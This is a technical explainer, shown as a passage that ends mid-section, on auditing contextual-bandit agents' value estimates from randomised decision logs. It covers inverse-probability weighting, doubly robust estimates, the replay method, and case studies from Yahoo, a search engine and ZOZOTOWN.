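# Auditing a learning agent's value estimates from randomised decision logs

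## What the audit measures and why known probabilities matter

Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made under one rule to estimate how well a different rule would have done. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, name medicine, digital advertising and recommendation systems as areas where it matters most, because live experiments there can be costly or unethical. An auditor can use the same records for the narrower purpose of checking a learning agent's predictions. Learning agents are programs that adjust their behaviour based on the results of their actions, and many of them predict the reward of every available action before choosing one. The auditor wants to know how wrong those predictions are, especially for actions the agent rarely takes.

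The usual model is the contextual bandit. In each round, the agent sees a context (a customer, a patient, a search query), picks one action from a list, and receives a reward, by convention a number between 0 and 1. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, give the example of a website that selects an advertisement for each visitor. The site learns whether the visitor clicked on the ad it showed, but not whether they would have clicked on another. Similarly, a doctor sees how a patient fares only on the treatment given.

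An agent's ordinary decisions give a skewed picture of its predictions, because the predictions for actions it doesn't take go unchecked. An agent that underrates an action tends to avoid it, and so collects little evidence that could correct the estimate. An agent that favours its highest estimates also tends to overestimate the actions it does take.

Randomisation can solve this problem. If the system chooses its action at random, using probabilities that it sets beforehand and records, an action with a one-in-ten chance will be chosen in about a tenth of the rounds, and the auditor can count each of those rounds ten times.

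### The logged decision

In *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2014) tried the method on the spelling corrector of a commercial search engine. For every round, they stored the context, the action, the reward, and the probability with which the system had drawn that action. An audit of predictions also needs the agent's value estimates at that moment. A record with all five items is a logged decision. For example, it might contain a returning customer on a phone, action B, a selection probability of 0.1, value estimates of 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B, and a reward of 1.

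The selection probability, or propensity, is the chance, fixed before the draw, that the system would choose a given action in a given context. The rule that assigns these chances is the logging policy. An auditor could in principle reconstruct the probabilities later from the agent's code, but a learning agent keeps changing, and the version that made a choice may no longer exist a few days later. Dudík and colleagues use "perfect logging" to mean that the log holds the true probabilities. They warn that engineering constraints in web search and advertising often make it impossible to know these probabilities perfectly.

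The value estimates for all the actions are worth storing, even though the basic calculation uses only the one for the action drawn, because the agent's estimate of a whole policy's value depends on all of them.

### The signed error and its estimator

Let q be the agent's value estimate for some action in some context, and μ the true expected reward there. The signed error is q − μ, which is positive when the agent overestimates. To combine many such errors into one number, the auditor chooses a target policy π, a rule that gives every action a probability in every context. The signed error under π is the average of q − μ over the contexts that arrived, with actions weighted by their probabilities under π. The target policy doesn't have to be one that anyone intends to deploy. For example, if π is "always choose B", the signed error under π is the average error of the agent's estimates for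 B.

The auditor never observes μ, only the reward r of the action drawn. The estimator puts r in the place of μ and repairs the proportions with an importance weight w, the target policy's probability of the logged action divided by its selection probability:

w = π(a | x) / p(a | x)

estimated signed error = (1/n) Σ w (q − r)

Here x is the context, a is the logged action, p is the selection probability, and the sum runs over the n logged decisions. Replacing q − r with the reward alone gives the ordinary inverse-probability estimator of a policy's value.

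As an example, suppose a shop has two banners, A and B, and for now a single kind of customer. The reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The table gives typical counts for 1,000 rounds.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Value estimate q | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| True mean reward μ | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Signed error q − μ | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| Times drawn | 900 | 100 |
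| Clicks | 450 | 55 |
| Sum of q − r | +90 | −15 |
| Weight w, uniform target policy | 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 | 0.5/0.1 = 5 |
| Weight w, "always B" | 0 | 1/0.1 = 10 |

The plain average of q − r is (90 − 15)/1,000, or +0.075, so the agent looks a little too optimistic. Subtracting 0.075 from both estimates, however, would make the one for B even worse. The plain average is the signed error when the target policy is the logging policy, so that every weight equals 1. It measures the average error for a shop that shows A nine times out of ten.

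Under a uniform target policy, which picks each banner half the time, the weighted total is 50 − 75 = −25, and the signed error is −0.025. Under "always B", only B's hundred rounds count, each weighted by ten, and the signed error is −0.15. Both errors have the opposite sign to the unweighted average. The agent prefers A even though B is the better banner.

Real counts vary around the typical ones. The standard error, roughly how far such an estimate tends to miss, is about 0.027 for the uniform target policy, so a thousand rounds are too few to distinguish −0.025 from zero. The auditor would need about 4,800 rounds to reduce the standard error to half of 0.025. The estimate for "always B" has a standard error of about 0.05 and is nearly three standard errors below zero, which is decent evidence of a real fault.

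B's hundred rounds, each with a weight of 5, account for about nine tenths of the variance in the uniform figure. How well the logging policy fits the question can matter more than the size of the log. In a simulation with 10,000 actions, Douglas and colleagues evaluated a target policy that chose among the ten most rewarding. A thousand observations from a logging policy that concentrated on ten promising actions gave the same accuracy as 100,000 from uniform logging.

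With only one kind of customer, the auditor doesn't need the weights and could average q − r over B's rounds. The weights become necessary when the probabilities vary with the context. Suppose two kinds of customer arrive equally often. The system shows B to the first kind with probability 0.5 and overestimates its value there by 0.10. It shows B to the second kind with probability 0.1 and underestimates its value there by 0.20. The average error for B across customers is −0.05. But five in six of B's rounds involve the first kind of customer, so the raw average over all of B's rounds is +0.05.

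Weighting by inverse probabilities comes from survey sampling. *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) set out a general technique for samples in which some members of a population were more likely to be selected than others. The Survey Statistician (2023) counts it among the founding works of the field, alongside Neyman's 1934 paper. In the formula given in the textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling*, the estimate of a population total is the sum of the sampled values, each divided by that member's probability of entering the sample. A household with a one-in-ten chance of selection therefore represents ten households. The auditor faces much the same problem, because each round is a small population of possible actions and the log samples only one of them.

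### The proof and its conditions

Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, prove in a few lines that inverse-probability weighting is unbiased for rewards, meaning right on average over repeated draws. The proof carries over to errors with hardly a change. Fix one round, and take its context and everything that happened earlier as given. For each action a, let R(a) be the reward that a would bring if the system chose it, its potential reward, with mean μ(a). The system draws a with probability p(a), so the expected value of one term of the estimator is

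E[w (q − r)] = Σₐ p(a) · [π(a)/p(a)] · (q(a) − E[R(a) | a drawn]).

The selection probabilities cancel, which leaves

Σₐ π(a) · (q(a) − E[R(a) | a drawn]).

If the draw carries no information about the potential rewards, then E[R(a) | a drawn] is simply μ(a), and the expression becomes

Σₐ π(a) · (q(a) − μ(a)),

the signed error under π in that context. Averaging over rounds finishes the proof. The argument works round by round, so it tolerates an agent that changes its odds and its estimates as it learns. The estimator then gives the average error of the successive estimates, each at the time when the agent used it. The running total of the gaps between w(q − r) and its expected value is a martingale, a sum whose expected next change, given everything so far, is zero; formal error bounds for logs of this kind build on that property.

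Cancelling p(a) is valid only where p(a) is above zero, so every action that π may take must have had a positive selection probability. This is called the overlap condition. If the shop had always shown A, the log would contain no rewards for B, whose mean reward could be anything between 0 and 1. The error of the estimate 0.40 could then lie anywhere from −0.60 to +0.40, however many rounds the shop ran. Some popular algorithms violate this condition by design. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, point out that upper-confidence-bound methods rule out this kind of inference because they always take the action with the highest optimistic estimate, which makes their choices deterministic given the past. Thompson sampling, which picks actions at random in line with the agent's current beliefs about them, does allow this inference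 as long as someone can compute its selection probabilities.

The p(a) in the weight must also be the p(a) used in the draw, or the two do not cancel. Suppose a faulty log gives the shop's probabilities as 0.8 and 0.2 when they were really 0.9 and 0.1. The expected audit result under the uniform target policy moves from −0.025 to about +0.019, so underestimation looks like overestimation. Small probabilities cause the most trouble, as Li and colleagues note, because the estimator divides by them. Researchers on recommendation systems weight a model's prediction errors in the same way, to allow for the fact that users rate only some items, but they have to estimate the chance that a given user rates a given film because nobody set it. *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (2024) states that the weighted error is unbiased when the learned propensities are accurate, and *Recommendations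 as Treatments* (2016) derives the bias that follows when they are not. An auditor with a randomised log can read the probabilities from the log instead of estimating them, provided that the logging worked.

The value estimates must be fixed before the agent draws an action, because the proof treats q(a) as a constant. A careless logging system could break this condition. Suppose the agent moves each estimate a tenth of the way towards every new reward, and the log stores the estimate after the update. The recorded q − r is then nine tenths of the true gap in every round, so the audit understates the error by ten per cent. If the agent moved its estimate all the way to the latest reward, the audit would show no error at all. Analysts who fit a reward model after the fact face the same problem. They usually solve it by splitting the data, as Agarwal and Kakade recommend, fitting the model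 on one half and evaluating it on the other, then swapping the halves. Recording the estimates at decision time makes splitting unnecessary. Waudby-Smith and colleagues require only that the reward predictor at each round use nothing but earlier data.

The target policy must also be chosen without using the data that will evaluate it. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) states this requirement for policies computed from data. An auditor who searches the log for the customers on whom the agent did worst, and then reports the error for those customers from the same log, will overstate that error.

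The remaining step, replacing E[R(a) | a drawn] with μ(a), requires the draw to be independent of the potential rewards, given the context and the past. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) describes a set-up in which, given the current context and the history, the action follows a distribution fixed by the logging policy, which may itself adapt to the history. In medical or economic data that people produced by their own choices, the corresponding assumption (unconfoundedness) is often the weakest one, because a doctor may react to something that the records omit. In a randomised log it holds by construction, as Douglas and colleagues stress, because the designer of the logging policy does the randomising. But it holds only while nobody interferes with the draw. If a shop assistant swaps B for A whenever a customer looks impatient, and the log doesn't record impatience, the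 recorded 0.1 no longer describes how B was chosen.

The notation R(a) also assumes that the reward depends only on this round's context and action. Douglas and colleagues find that reasonable for a home page with a single recommendation slot, but doubtful for feeds with several slots or for social platforms, where what one user sees can affect another. Earlier actions can also change which contexts arrive later. Waudby-Smith and colleagues allow contexts and rewards to drift and to depend on past contexts, but not on past actions. If they do depend on past actions, the intervals still cover a well-defined quantity, but it describes the target policy's expected performance after the actions the logging policy actually took.

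### The audit inside the doubly robust estimate

People who evaluate policies have been computing this signed error for years, mostly without reporting it. The easiest way to value a target policy is to take the predictions at face value and average them over its choices, which is known as the direct method. Dudík and colleagues show that the bias of this method equals the target policy's average of the predicted minus the true mean reward. That is the signed error under another name. For them it is a nuisance, and they remove it with a doubly robust estimator, which starts from the predictions and adds a weighted correction:

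doubly robust value = (1/n) Σ [ Σₐ π(a | x) q(x, a) + w (r − q) ].

The inner sum is what the agent claims the target policy is worth in context x. Turn the sign of the correction round and the formula reads

doubly robust value = claimed value − estimated signed error.

In the shop, the agent's claimed value for the uniform target policy is (0.60 + 0.40)/2 = 0.50. Subtracting the error of −0.025 gives the true value, 0.525. For "always B", the claimed value is 0.40 and the corrected value is 0.55. Any team that already produces doubly robust estimates from the agent's own predictions has therefore already computed the audit, and only needs to report the correction separately.

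The correction can be large when a model is too simple for its task, as Dudík and colleagues found in experiments on nine public classification datasets. They treated each possible label as an action and hid the outcome of every label except one drawn uniformly at random. Because they had the full data, they knew the right answer. Over 500 repetitions per dataset, the inverse-probability and doubly robust estimates were both unbiased, while the direct method, which relied on a linear model of the losses, had a much larger bias. The doubly robust estimates also varied less than the inverse-probability estimates.

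Averaging w(q − r) also reduces scatter in the audit. An auditor could instead estimate the signed error as the claimed value minus the inverse-probability estimate of the real value. The two estimates have the same expected value, because the weighted average of the predictions equals the claimed value in expectation. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* relies on the same identity in its proof. Suppose B comes up 110 times instead of 100, with both banners earning clicks at their true rates. The average of w(q − r) moves from −0.025 to −0.033. The claimed value minus the weighted reward moves further, from −0.025 to −0.050, because the ten extra rounds add their whole reward to the sum instead of just their error. The standard errors of the two estimates are 0.027 and 0.035, respectively.

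Both versions are special cases of an audit that subtracts a doubly robust value from the agent's claim. That value is built on a reward model m, which is fixed in advance and can be separate from the agent's own estimates. Setting m to zero gives the claim minus the weighted reward, and setting m equal to the agent's estimates gives the average of w(q − r). A better m reduces the noise, though not always by much. In the shop, even a perfect m would only lower the standard error from 0.027 to 0.026, because nearly all the noise comes from whether B's few viewers happened to click.

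Auditors can misunderstand the term "doubly robust", which describes an estimate of a policy's value that is unbiased if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. The average of w(q − r) lacks this protection because the audit is testing the predictions. If every prediction is exactly right, the audit gives zero on average even with wrong probabilities. If the predictions are off, wrong probabilities distort the measured size of the error and sometimes its sign, as happened with the faulty log. A second, accurate reward model would restore the protection, but an auditor who had one would have little need for the log.

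### Cancelling errors, calibration and squared error

The signed error can be near zero even when the estimates are wrong. For a target policy that picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, the signed error is 0.6 × 0.10 − 0.4 × 0.15 = 0, although both estimates are wrong. Using more target policies helps because each one tests a different mixture. In a shop this small, the policies "always A" and "always B" would together reveal any error. With thousands of kinds of customer, the auditor cannot test every combination and has to choose a grouping.

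A natural way to group the decisions is by the predictions themselves. A predictor is calibrated if, among all the cases where it gives 0.60, the average reward is 0.60, and likewise at every other level. The auditor groups the logged decisions by value estimate, adds up w(q − r) within each group, and divides by the number of choices the target policy would have made in that group. In the shop, the group at 0.60 shows an error of +0.10 and the group at 0.40 an error of −0.15, so the errors no longer cancel. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) develops this idea for predictions of long-run reward and estimates the miscalibration from logs with doubly robust terms. When future rewards carry no weight, its criterion reduces to ordinary calibration.

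Errors can still cancel inside a group. If the agent predicts a click rate of 0.60 for two equally common kinds of customer whose true rates are 0.80 and 0.40, it is perfectly calibrated but wrong by 0.20 for every customer. Van der Laan and Kallus therefore describe calibration as a minimal requirement. They bound a value predictor's error by two parts, its calibration error and the error that would remain after replacing each output with the best possible value. The second part can remain because customers who received the same output would still share a value after the replacement.

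Squaring the errors would stop the cancelling, but a log with one noisy reward per decision does not reveal the squared error of a value estimate. The auditor can compute (q − r)², whose expected value for a given context and action is

E[(q − r)²] = (q − μ)² + the variance of the reward.

The raw figure for each banner is the estimate's squared error plus the noise of the clicks, which gives 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26 for banner A and 0.0225 + 0.2475 = 0.27 for banner B. B's estimate has more than twice the squared error of A's, but the raw figures are nearly equal because most of each is click noise. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, makes the same distinction for yes-or-no outcomes between the probability, which is the quantity of interest, and the outcome, which is an inherently noisy sign of it.

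The auditor could subtract the noise if they knew how much there was, but the log does not show this. For example, two shops might have no returning customers and no context that helps to predict a click. In the first, every customer clicks with probability 0.5, while in the second, half the customers are certain to click and half are certain not to. An agent that always predicts 0.5 has no error in the first shop and an error of 0.5 for every customer in the second, but both logs look like the same series of coin flips.

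*Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) works out how often contexts must repeat before confidence intervals for the mean reward can shrink as the log grows. If contexts practically never recur, any interval that is valid without assumptions about the data must also be wide enough to contain the next noisy reward, so it cannot shrink, however long the log. Shrinking intervals become possible if the number of distinct contexts is well below the square of the sample size. For a thousand observations that threshold is near a million contexts, but B has only a hundred of those observations, so its threshold is near ten thousand.

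Their method uses contexts that occur at least twice. It squares the gap between the average reward and the prediction, then subtracts the part that noise alone would produce. With exactly two rewards r₁ and r₂ for the same context and action, the formula simplifies to (r₁ − q)(r₂ − q). The noise in one reward is independent of the noise in the other, so the product averages (q − μ)². van der Laan and Kallus use a similar method to estimate squared calibration error. They multiply the error of one decision by the average error of its group, estimated without that decision. Predictions recur, at least roughly, even when contexts do not, so an auditor can measure squared calibration error in logs where the squared error of the individual estimates cannot be measured.

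Comparing two predictors is easier, because both are scored against the same rewards. Let q₁ and q₂ be their estimates for the logged action. The r² terms cancel in the difference (q₁ − r)² − (q₂ − r)², which removes the reward variance and leaves an expected value of (q₁ − μ)² − (q₂ − μ)². Weighting the difference by w then gives an unbiased estimate of the difference in squared error under the target policy, under the same conditions as before. In the shop, a rival that predicts 0.50 for both banners has a mean squared error 0.015 lower than the agent's under the uniform target policy, with a standard error of about 0.005. The comparison can still show that the rival is better when no context repeats, although the auditor then cannot tell how accurate either predictor is.

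## Yahoo's news page: checking offline estimates against live traffic

The estimators described so far are right on average if the log meets the conditions of the proof, but a company that runs a complicated website can't be sure that its log does. One way to check is to compare a policy's click rate estimated from the log with its click rate among live visitors over the same period. Yahoo did this on its front page in 2009 and 2010, and engineers at a commercial search engine did it in 2013. Both groups reported that the two rates agreed closely.

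Yahoo ran its test on the Today Module, the most prominent panel on the page. Human editors maintained a pool of about 20 news articles, and the system highlighted one of them for each visitor. The context was what Yahoo knew about the visitor, such as age and gender, and the reward was a click on the highlighted article. For a random share of visitors, known as the random bucket, the system chose the article uniformly at random from the pool instead of using predictions.

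*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) used these records to compare recommendation algorithms. On about 36 million random visits from one week in May 2009, its new algorithm, LinUCB, got 12.5 per cent more clicks than a standard method that treated all visitors alike. The comparison used only logged data, so the figure is reliable only if the evaluation method, called replay, is reliable.

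### How replay works

Replay goes through the log one visit at a time:

1. Show the algorithm the visitor's features and the available articles, but not which article Yahoo displayed or whether the visitor clicked.
2. Let the algorithm choose an article.
3. If it chooses the logged article, keep the visit. Add the reward to the running total and let the algorithm learn from it.
4. If it chooses any other article, discard the visit and leave the algorithm exactly as it was.

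The estimated click rate is the number of clicks on kept visits divided by the number of kept visits. The algorithm must not learn from discarded visits, because the extra feedback would let it improve faster than it could in live service.

When each of K articles is equally likely to be shown, the logged article matches the algorithm's choice with probability 1/K, whatever that choice is. With 20 articles and a million logged visits, replay therefore keeps about 50,000 visits, give or take a couple of hundred, and discards the rest.

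Importance weights don't avoid this loss. If the target policy always picks one article for a given visitor, the inverse-probability estimator gives a matching visit a weight of 20 and every other visit a weight of zero. As *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out, this widens the range of the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between 0 and K. For a fixed policy, the only difference between the two methods is that replay divides by the actual number of matches and weighting divides by the expected number. With a click rate of 5 per cent and a million visits, both have a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. If half the visitors clicked, replay would be more precise, with a standard error of 0.22 points against 0.31 for weighting.

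### Algorithms that learn

An algorithm that learns is harder to evaluate than a fixed policy, because each choice depends on what it has already seen. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, prove that replay can still give the right answer on average. Suppose that the algorithm has built up some history of kept visits, and that it would choose article a for a visitor with context x. The chance that the next logged visit has this context, matches the choice and brings reward r is

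P(x) · (1/K) · P(r | x, a).

The factor 1/K is the same for every context, article and history, so it cancels when only kept visits are counted. Given the same history, the next kept visit therefore has the same distribution as the next live visit. Replay and live service both start from an empty history, so by induction any given history has the same probability in both, however the algorithm's choices depend on its history.

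The proof assumes that visits are independent draws from one fixed distribution. With 20 articles, the thousandth visit the algorithm keeps is, on average, the 20,000th in the log, and readers may behave differently by then if the news has changed. Replay needs the assumption because it treats the kept visits as if they were consecutive. An audit of logged value estimates doesn't need it, because it uses each estimate as it stood when the agent made it.

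Replay also depends on the log showing each article with equal probability. Suppose a log shows article A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and two equally common kinds of visitor arrive. The target policy shows A to the first kind, who click half the time, and B to the second kind, who click 30 per cent of the time. Its true click rate is 40 per cent, but replay keeps nine visits of the first kind for every one of the second, so it estimates 48 per cent. Li and colleagues note that rejection sampling can correct this but needs more data. In this example, it would keep only one in nine of the matches on A, so that both kinds of visit are kept with probability 0.1.

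The theorem requires each action to have an equal chance of being assigned, which random assignment alone doesn't guarantee. *Budget-Constrained Causal Bandits* (2026) calls its replay unbiased because the data came from a randomised trial, but the trial assigned 85 per cent of people to treatment and 15 per cent to control. Thompson sampling, one of the algorithms the paper tested, proposed treatment in 53 per cent of cases, but treatment made up 85 per cent of its kept decisions.

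Even when replay is right on average, a single run may be far off. Li and colleagues give an extreme example with two actions, one of which always pays 1 and the other 0. The algorithm picks an action based on the first visitor's context, which is a coin flip, and repeats that action forever. Its expected average reward is 0.5, but every run returns either 0 or 1, however long the log. For a fixed policy, by contrast, they show that the error shrinks as the log grows, roughly in proportion to √(Kg/L), where K is the number of articles, g the policy's click rate and L the number of logged visits. Doubling the number of articles therefore doubles the log needed for the same precision.

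The estimates for the practical algorithms they tried were much more stable than in the extreme case. They ran each algorithm on 100 random halves of over four million visits from a single day and measured how much the estimated click rate varied. The standard deviation was about 2.4 per cent of the mean for ε-greedy, which explores by picking a random article a fixed share of the time, and below 1.5 per cent for LinUCB and for UCB, a simpler version that ignores the context.

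Even with repeated runs, replay measures how well an algorithm does early on, because a log of T visits gives it only about T/K visits to learn from. A longer log doesn't help if readers' interests have changed by the time the extra visits arrive. Nicol, Mary and Preux (2014), in *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques*, call this problem time acceleration, and argue that it favours algorithms that learn a crude model quickly over those that learn a better one slowly. They suspect it explains why an algorithm much like UCB, which ignored the context, won a public competition on Yahoo data.

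To remedy this, they draw K × T visits from the log with replacement, replay them, and average the results over many such samples. The algorithm then learns from about T visits per sample. Because each record appears about K times in every sample, they add a little noise to the contexts to stop the algorithm from memorising them. This method lengthens the learning period, but it can't add information about a fixed policy.

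A partial replication of the LinUCB study suggests that the length of the replay matters. Van Emden and Kaptein (2018), in *contextual*, used 37 million visits from the public version of the Yahoo log. The original conclusions held after one day of data. But when they ran the algorithms for about eight days, with each learning from only 1 per cent of the data, ε-greedy rose from last place to third, and the version of LinUCB that had done best with scarce data fell behind the simpler version. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) uses replay only for the shape and ordering of the learning curves, and relies on weighted estimators for the value of a fixed policy. The replication gives some reason to doubt even the ordering, unless the replay lasts about as long as the algorithm would run in service.

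### The comparison with live visitors

Li and colleagues began with a policy that didn't learn during the replay. For the first ten days of November 2009, a separate group of visitors saw whichever article a click-rate model ranked highest. The model was updated every five minutes. The researchers extracted the list of top-ranked articles and replayed it on the random bucket, which held about 40 million visits from the same ten days. With about 20 articles in the pool, that leaves roughly two million matches.

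The offline and live click rates were very close, both for individual articles and overall on each day. The paper shows this in graphs, with all click rates rescaled by a secret constant, and doesn't state an average gap. The errors shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of kept visits, as the theory predicts. The comparison of individual articles covered only winners with more than 20,000 live views, because the live click rates of the others were too noisy to check the estimates against.

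The match also depended on the researchers counting consecutive views of one article by one person as a single visit. People in the live group often saw the same winning article several times in a row, and probably became less likely to click on it each time, while people in the random bucket usually saw a different article on each visit. The repeated views break the assumption that visits are independent.

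The researchers then turned to three models that kept learning. One served the article with the highest click rate overall, another did so within each of 18 groups defined by age and gender, and a third predicted clicks from each visitor's features. Each model had its own group of live visitors, with at least about two million views a day. The offline and live click rates could not be compared directly, because Yahoo sometimes forced particular articles onto the page for business reasons and didn't log it. The researchers expected this to affect all the models about equally on any given day, so they divided each model's offline click rate by its live one and checked whether the ratios for different models moved together.

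| Models compared | Period | Slope of the fitted line | Standard deviation of the residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall favourite and group favourites | 16 days, May 2009 | 1.019 | 0.056 |
| Overall favourite and personalised model | 18 days, May–June 2010 | 1.113 | 0.075 |

A slope of 1 would be ideal. If the fitted line passes through the origin, a slope of 1.113 means that replay overestimated one model by about 11 per cent relative to the other. Li and colleagues attribute the difference between offline and live results to the business rules and to faults in the live system, such as delays in updating the models, and conclude that replay preserves the models' relative performance. That seems a little generous, because a distortion of 11 per cent is nearly as large as the 12.5 per cent advantage that the earlier study reported for LinUCB, and much larger than the variation between repeated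 runs. The comparison also tests only relative performance. Since the daily effect of the business rules was unknown, the ratios can't confirm any learning algorithm's absolute click rate.

### Unequal probabilities in a search engine

Uniform randomisation was tolerable at Yahoo because editors had already picked every article in the pool. A search engine can't choose uniformly among the possible spelling corrections for a query, because many of them are bad. The search-engine study by Li and colleagues therefore chose among corrections with unequal probabilities.

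The spelling corrector starts with a list of scored candidates for what the user meant. Someone who types "CCN" may want CNN or may in fact want CCN. The engine can send several candidates to the next stage, and the action is the set it sends. For a small fraction of users during one week in late 2013, the system always included the top candidate and added each of the others with a probability that was lower the further its score was below the top candidate's. The engineers tuned the formula to keep these probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. The week yielded about 15 million search result pages.

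The probability of selecting a set follows from the selection probabilities of the individual candidates. Suppose there are three optional candidates with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the system draws each one separately. The chance of sending the first and third but not the second is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045, which gives that set a weight of about 22 under a policy that would send it. Favouring high-scoring candidates protects users and reduces the variance if the target policy favours the same ones. However, the log can't be used to evaluate a policy that would leave out the top candidate, because the system always included it.

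During the same week, another policy for selecting candidates was serving live users. Li and colleagues estimated its results from the randomised log and compared them with the live results. For their main measure, an undisclosed score based on clicks, the daily estimates centred on the live values. The estimated and live daily click rates were also close, with no statistically significant gap and 95 per cent confidence intervals roughly 0.01 wide. Because the click rates were rescaled for secrecy, that width can't be converted into actual clicks. The estimates also tracked how clicks were spread over positions on the page and over the seconds after a query.

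They computed a second estimate that ignored the selection probabilities and averaged the rewards wherever the policy's choice matched the log, which is equivalent to plain replay for a fixed policy. This estimate's error was much larger, as the example with articles A and B would suggest.

The engineers also used offline estimates to help choose a new model. They trained the candidates on two thirds of a similar dataset, then tested the chosen model on live users for two weeks. It beat the existing system by a statistically significant margin. This is good evidence that the estimates were useful for choosing a policy, but one success isn't enough to tell how often they would lead engineers to choose a policy worse than the existing one.

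### Average rewards and the agent's errors

In both studies, the live results confirmed estimates of a policy's average reward. The agent's value estimates affect that calculation only through the actions they lead to. An algorithm that predicts double the true click rate for every article, such as 8 per cent for one that really earns 4 per cent, still ranks the articles perfectly. Its offline and live click rates will agree even though all its predictions are too high.

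The comparison also leaves out any article that the algorithm underrates and therefore never shows. If the offline estimates are too high for younger readers and too low for older ones, the errors can cancel.

A match offers some reassurance about the log, because the audit uses the same draws, rewards and selection probabilities. But the reassurance is strongest for actions that the live policy took often. If the policy takes an action in 1 per cent of rounds and a fault halves the action's logged selection probability, its weight doubles. This raises the estimated average reward by only about 1 per cent if the action earns a typical reward. A daily comparison could easily miss that, but an audit of that one action would report twice the true error.

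An auditor could have used Yahoo's random bucket to test the algorithm's predictions directly, even on the visits that replay discards. For every visit, the auditor would record the algorithm's prediction for the logged article before deciding whether to keep the visit, then compare the prediction with whether the user clicked. This doesn't affect the replay as long as the algorithm learns only from the kept visits. Under a uniform target policy, every visit has a weight of 1, so the signed error can be calculated from all one million visits instead of the 50,000 that replay keeps.

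Narrower questions would again leave less data for each estimate. A million visits and a stable pool of 20 articles give about 50,000 visits per article, including those the algorithm would never choose. Splitting these evenly among 18 groups of readers leaves about 2,800 visits for each combination of article and group. At a click rate of 4 per cent, the standard error is then about 0.37 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a prediction error of a full point but not one of a quarter of a point.

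## ZOZOTOWN's shop logs: trading bias against variance

Yahoo's public log came from a single policy, so outside researchers couldn't use it to repeat the comparison with live visitors. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) released a log from ZOZOTOWN, the largest online fashion shop in Japan, that makes such a comparison possible. For seven days in late November 2019, the site picked one of two policies at random each time it recommended clothes to a visitor. One policy, called Random, gave every item an equal chance of being shown. The other was Thompson sampling, which favours items with a higher estimated chance of being clicked.

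In the campaign that covered all 80 items, visitors clicked on 0.35 per cent of Random's 1.4 million impressions and 0.50 per cent of Thompson sampling's 12.2 million. Each row of the log gives the item, its position on the page, whether the visitor clicked, and the probability that the policy would show that item in that position. A researcher can estimate Thompson sampling's click rate from Random's log, or the reverse, and check the estimate against the click rate measured live.

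The page showed three items side by side. Eighty items make 492,960 ordered triples, so most triples are too rare to evaluate. Saito and colleagues assume that a click depends only on the item and its position, which leaves 240 item-position combinations, though they accept that an attractive item may affect clicks on its neighbours. They calculated the selection probabilities by simulating each policy from its stored parameters, so the recorded values are approximations. In an earlier workshop paper, also titled *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, Saito, Aihara and colleagues add that neither policy used information about the visitor, and that Thompson sampling had trained for over a month and stabilised before logging began.

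The log doesn't include the agent's value estimates, but an auditor could recover them by rebuilding the policy with the released software. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each item's click rate, and the mean of that distribution can serve as the agent's value estimate for that item. Random's log has about 17,000 rows per item, so the signed error for one item would have a standard error of about 0.045 percentage points. With a typical click rate of 0.35 per cent, the audit could detect only errors of about a quarter of that rate or more.

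### How small probabilities inflate the variance

Each logged decision adds w(q − r) to the audit, where w is the importance weight, q the value estimate and r the reward. The variance of this term is its mean square minus the square of its mean. For a given context, the mean square is

Σₐ p · (π/p)² · E[(q − r)²] = Σₐ (π²/p) · [(q − μ)² + σ²],

where σ² is the variance of the reward around its mean μ. Only one of the two factors of p in the denominator cancels. Averaging over contexts and dividing by the number of decisions gives

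variance = (1/n) · { average over contexts of Σₐ (π²/p) · [(q − μ)² + σ²] − (signed error)² }.

Setting q to zero gives the variance of the ordinary inverse-probability estimate of a policy's value, apart from the last term, which becomes the square of that value. The formula treats the contexts as a sample from a wider population. If the auditor only cares about the visitors who came, the variance is smaller because differences between contexts no longer count as noise. Douglas and colleagues leave those differences out of their formula for policy values.

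The shop with two banners showed B with probability 0.1, while the target policy chose each banner half the time. B contributes 0.675 to the sum and A only 0.072. If the shop had shown B with probability 0.01, B would contribute 6.75, and the standard error over 1,000 rounds would rise from 0.027 to 0.083.

The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², summarises this loss. It is the number of equally weighted rounds that would be about as informative, provided that the rewards are about equally noisy for every action. For the uniform target policy, the shop's 1,000 rounds have an effective sample size of about 360. With B at 0.01, it is about 40.

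This measure can be misleading if the rarest action never appears in the log. Suppose B has a probability of 0.0005. There is a 61 per cent chance that it won't appear in 1,000 rounds. Every logged weight is then the same and the formula gives 1,000, even though the log has no data on an action the target policy chooses half the time. The auditor can detect the problem from the average weight, which would be 0.5 when it should be close to 1. The auditor can also calculate the expected figure from the probabilities, as n divided by the average of Σ π²/p, which gives 2 here.

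### Remedies for large weights

The simplest remedy is clipping, which caps every weight at some limit M:

clipped audit = (1/n) Σ min(w, M) · (q − r).

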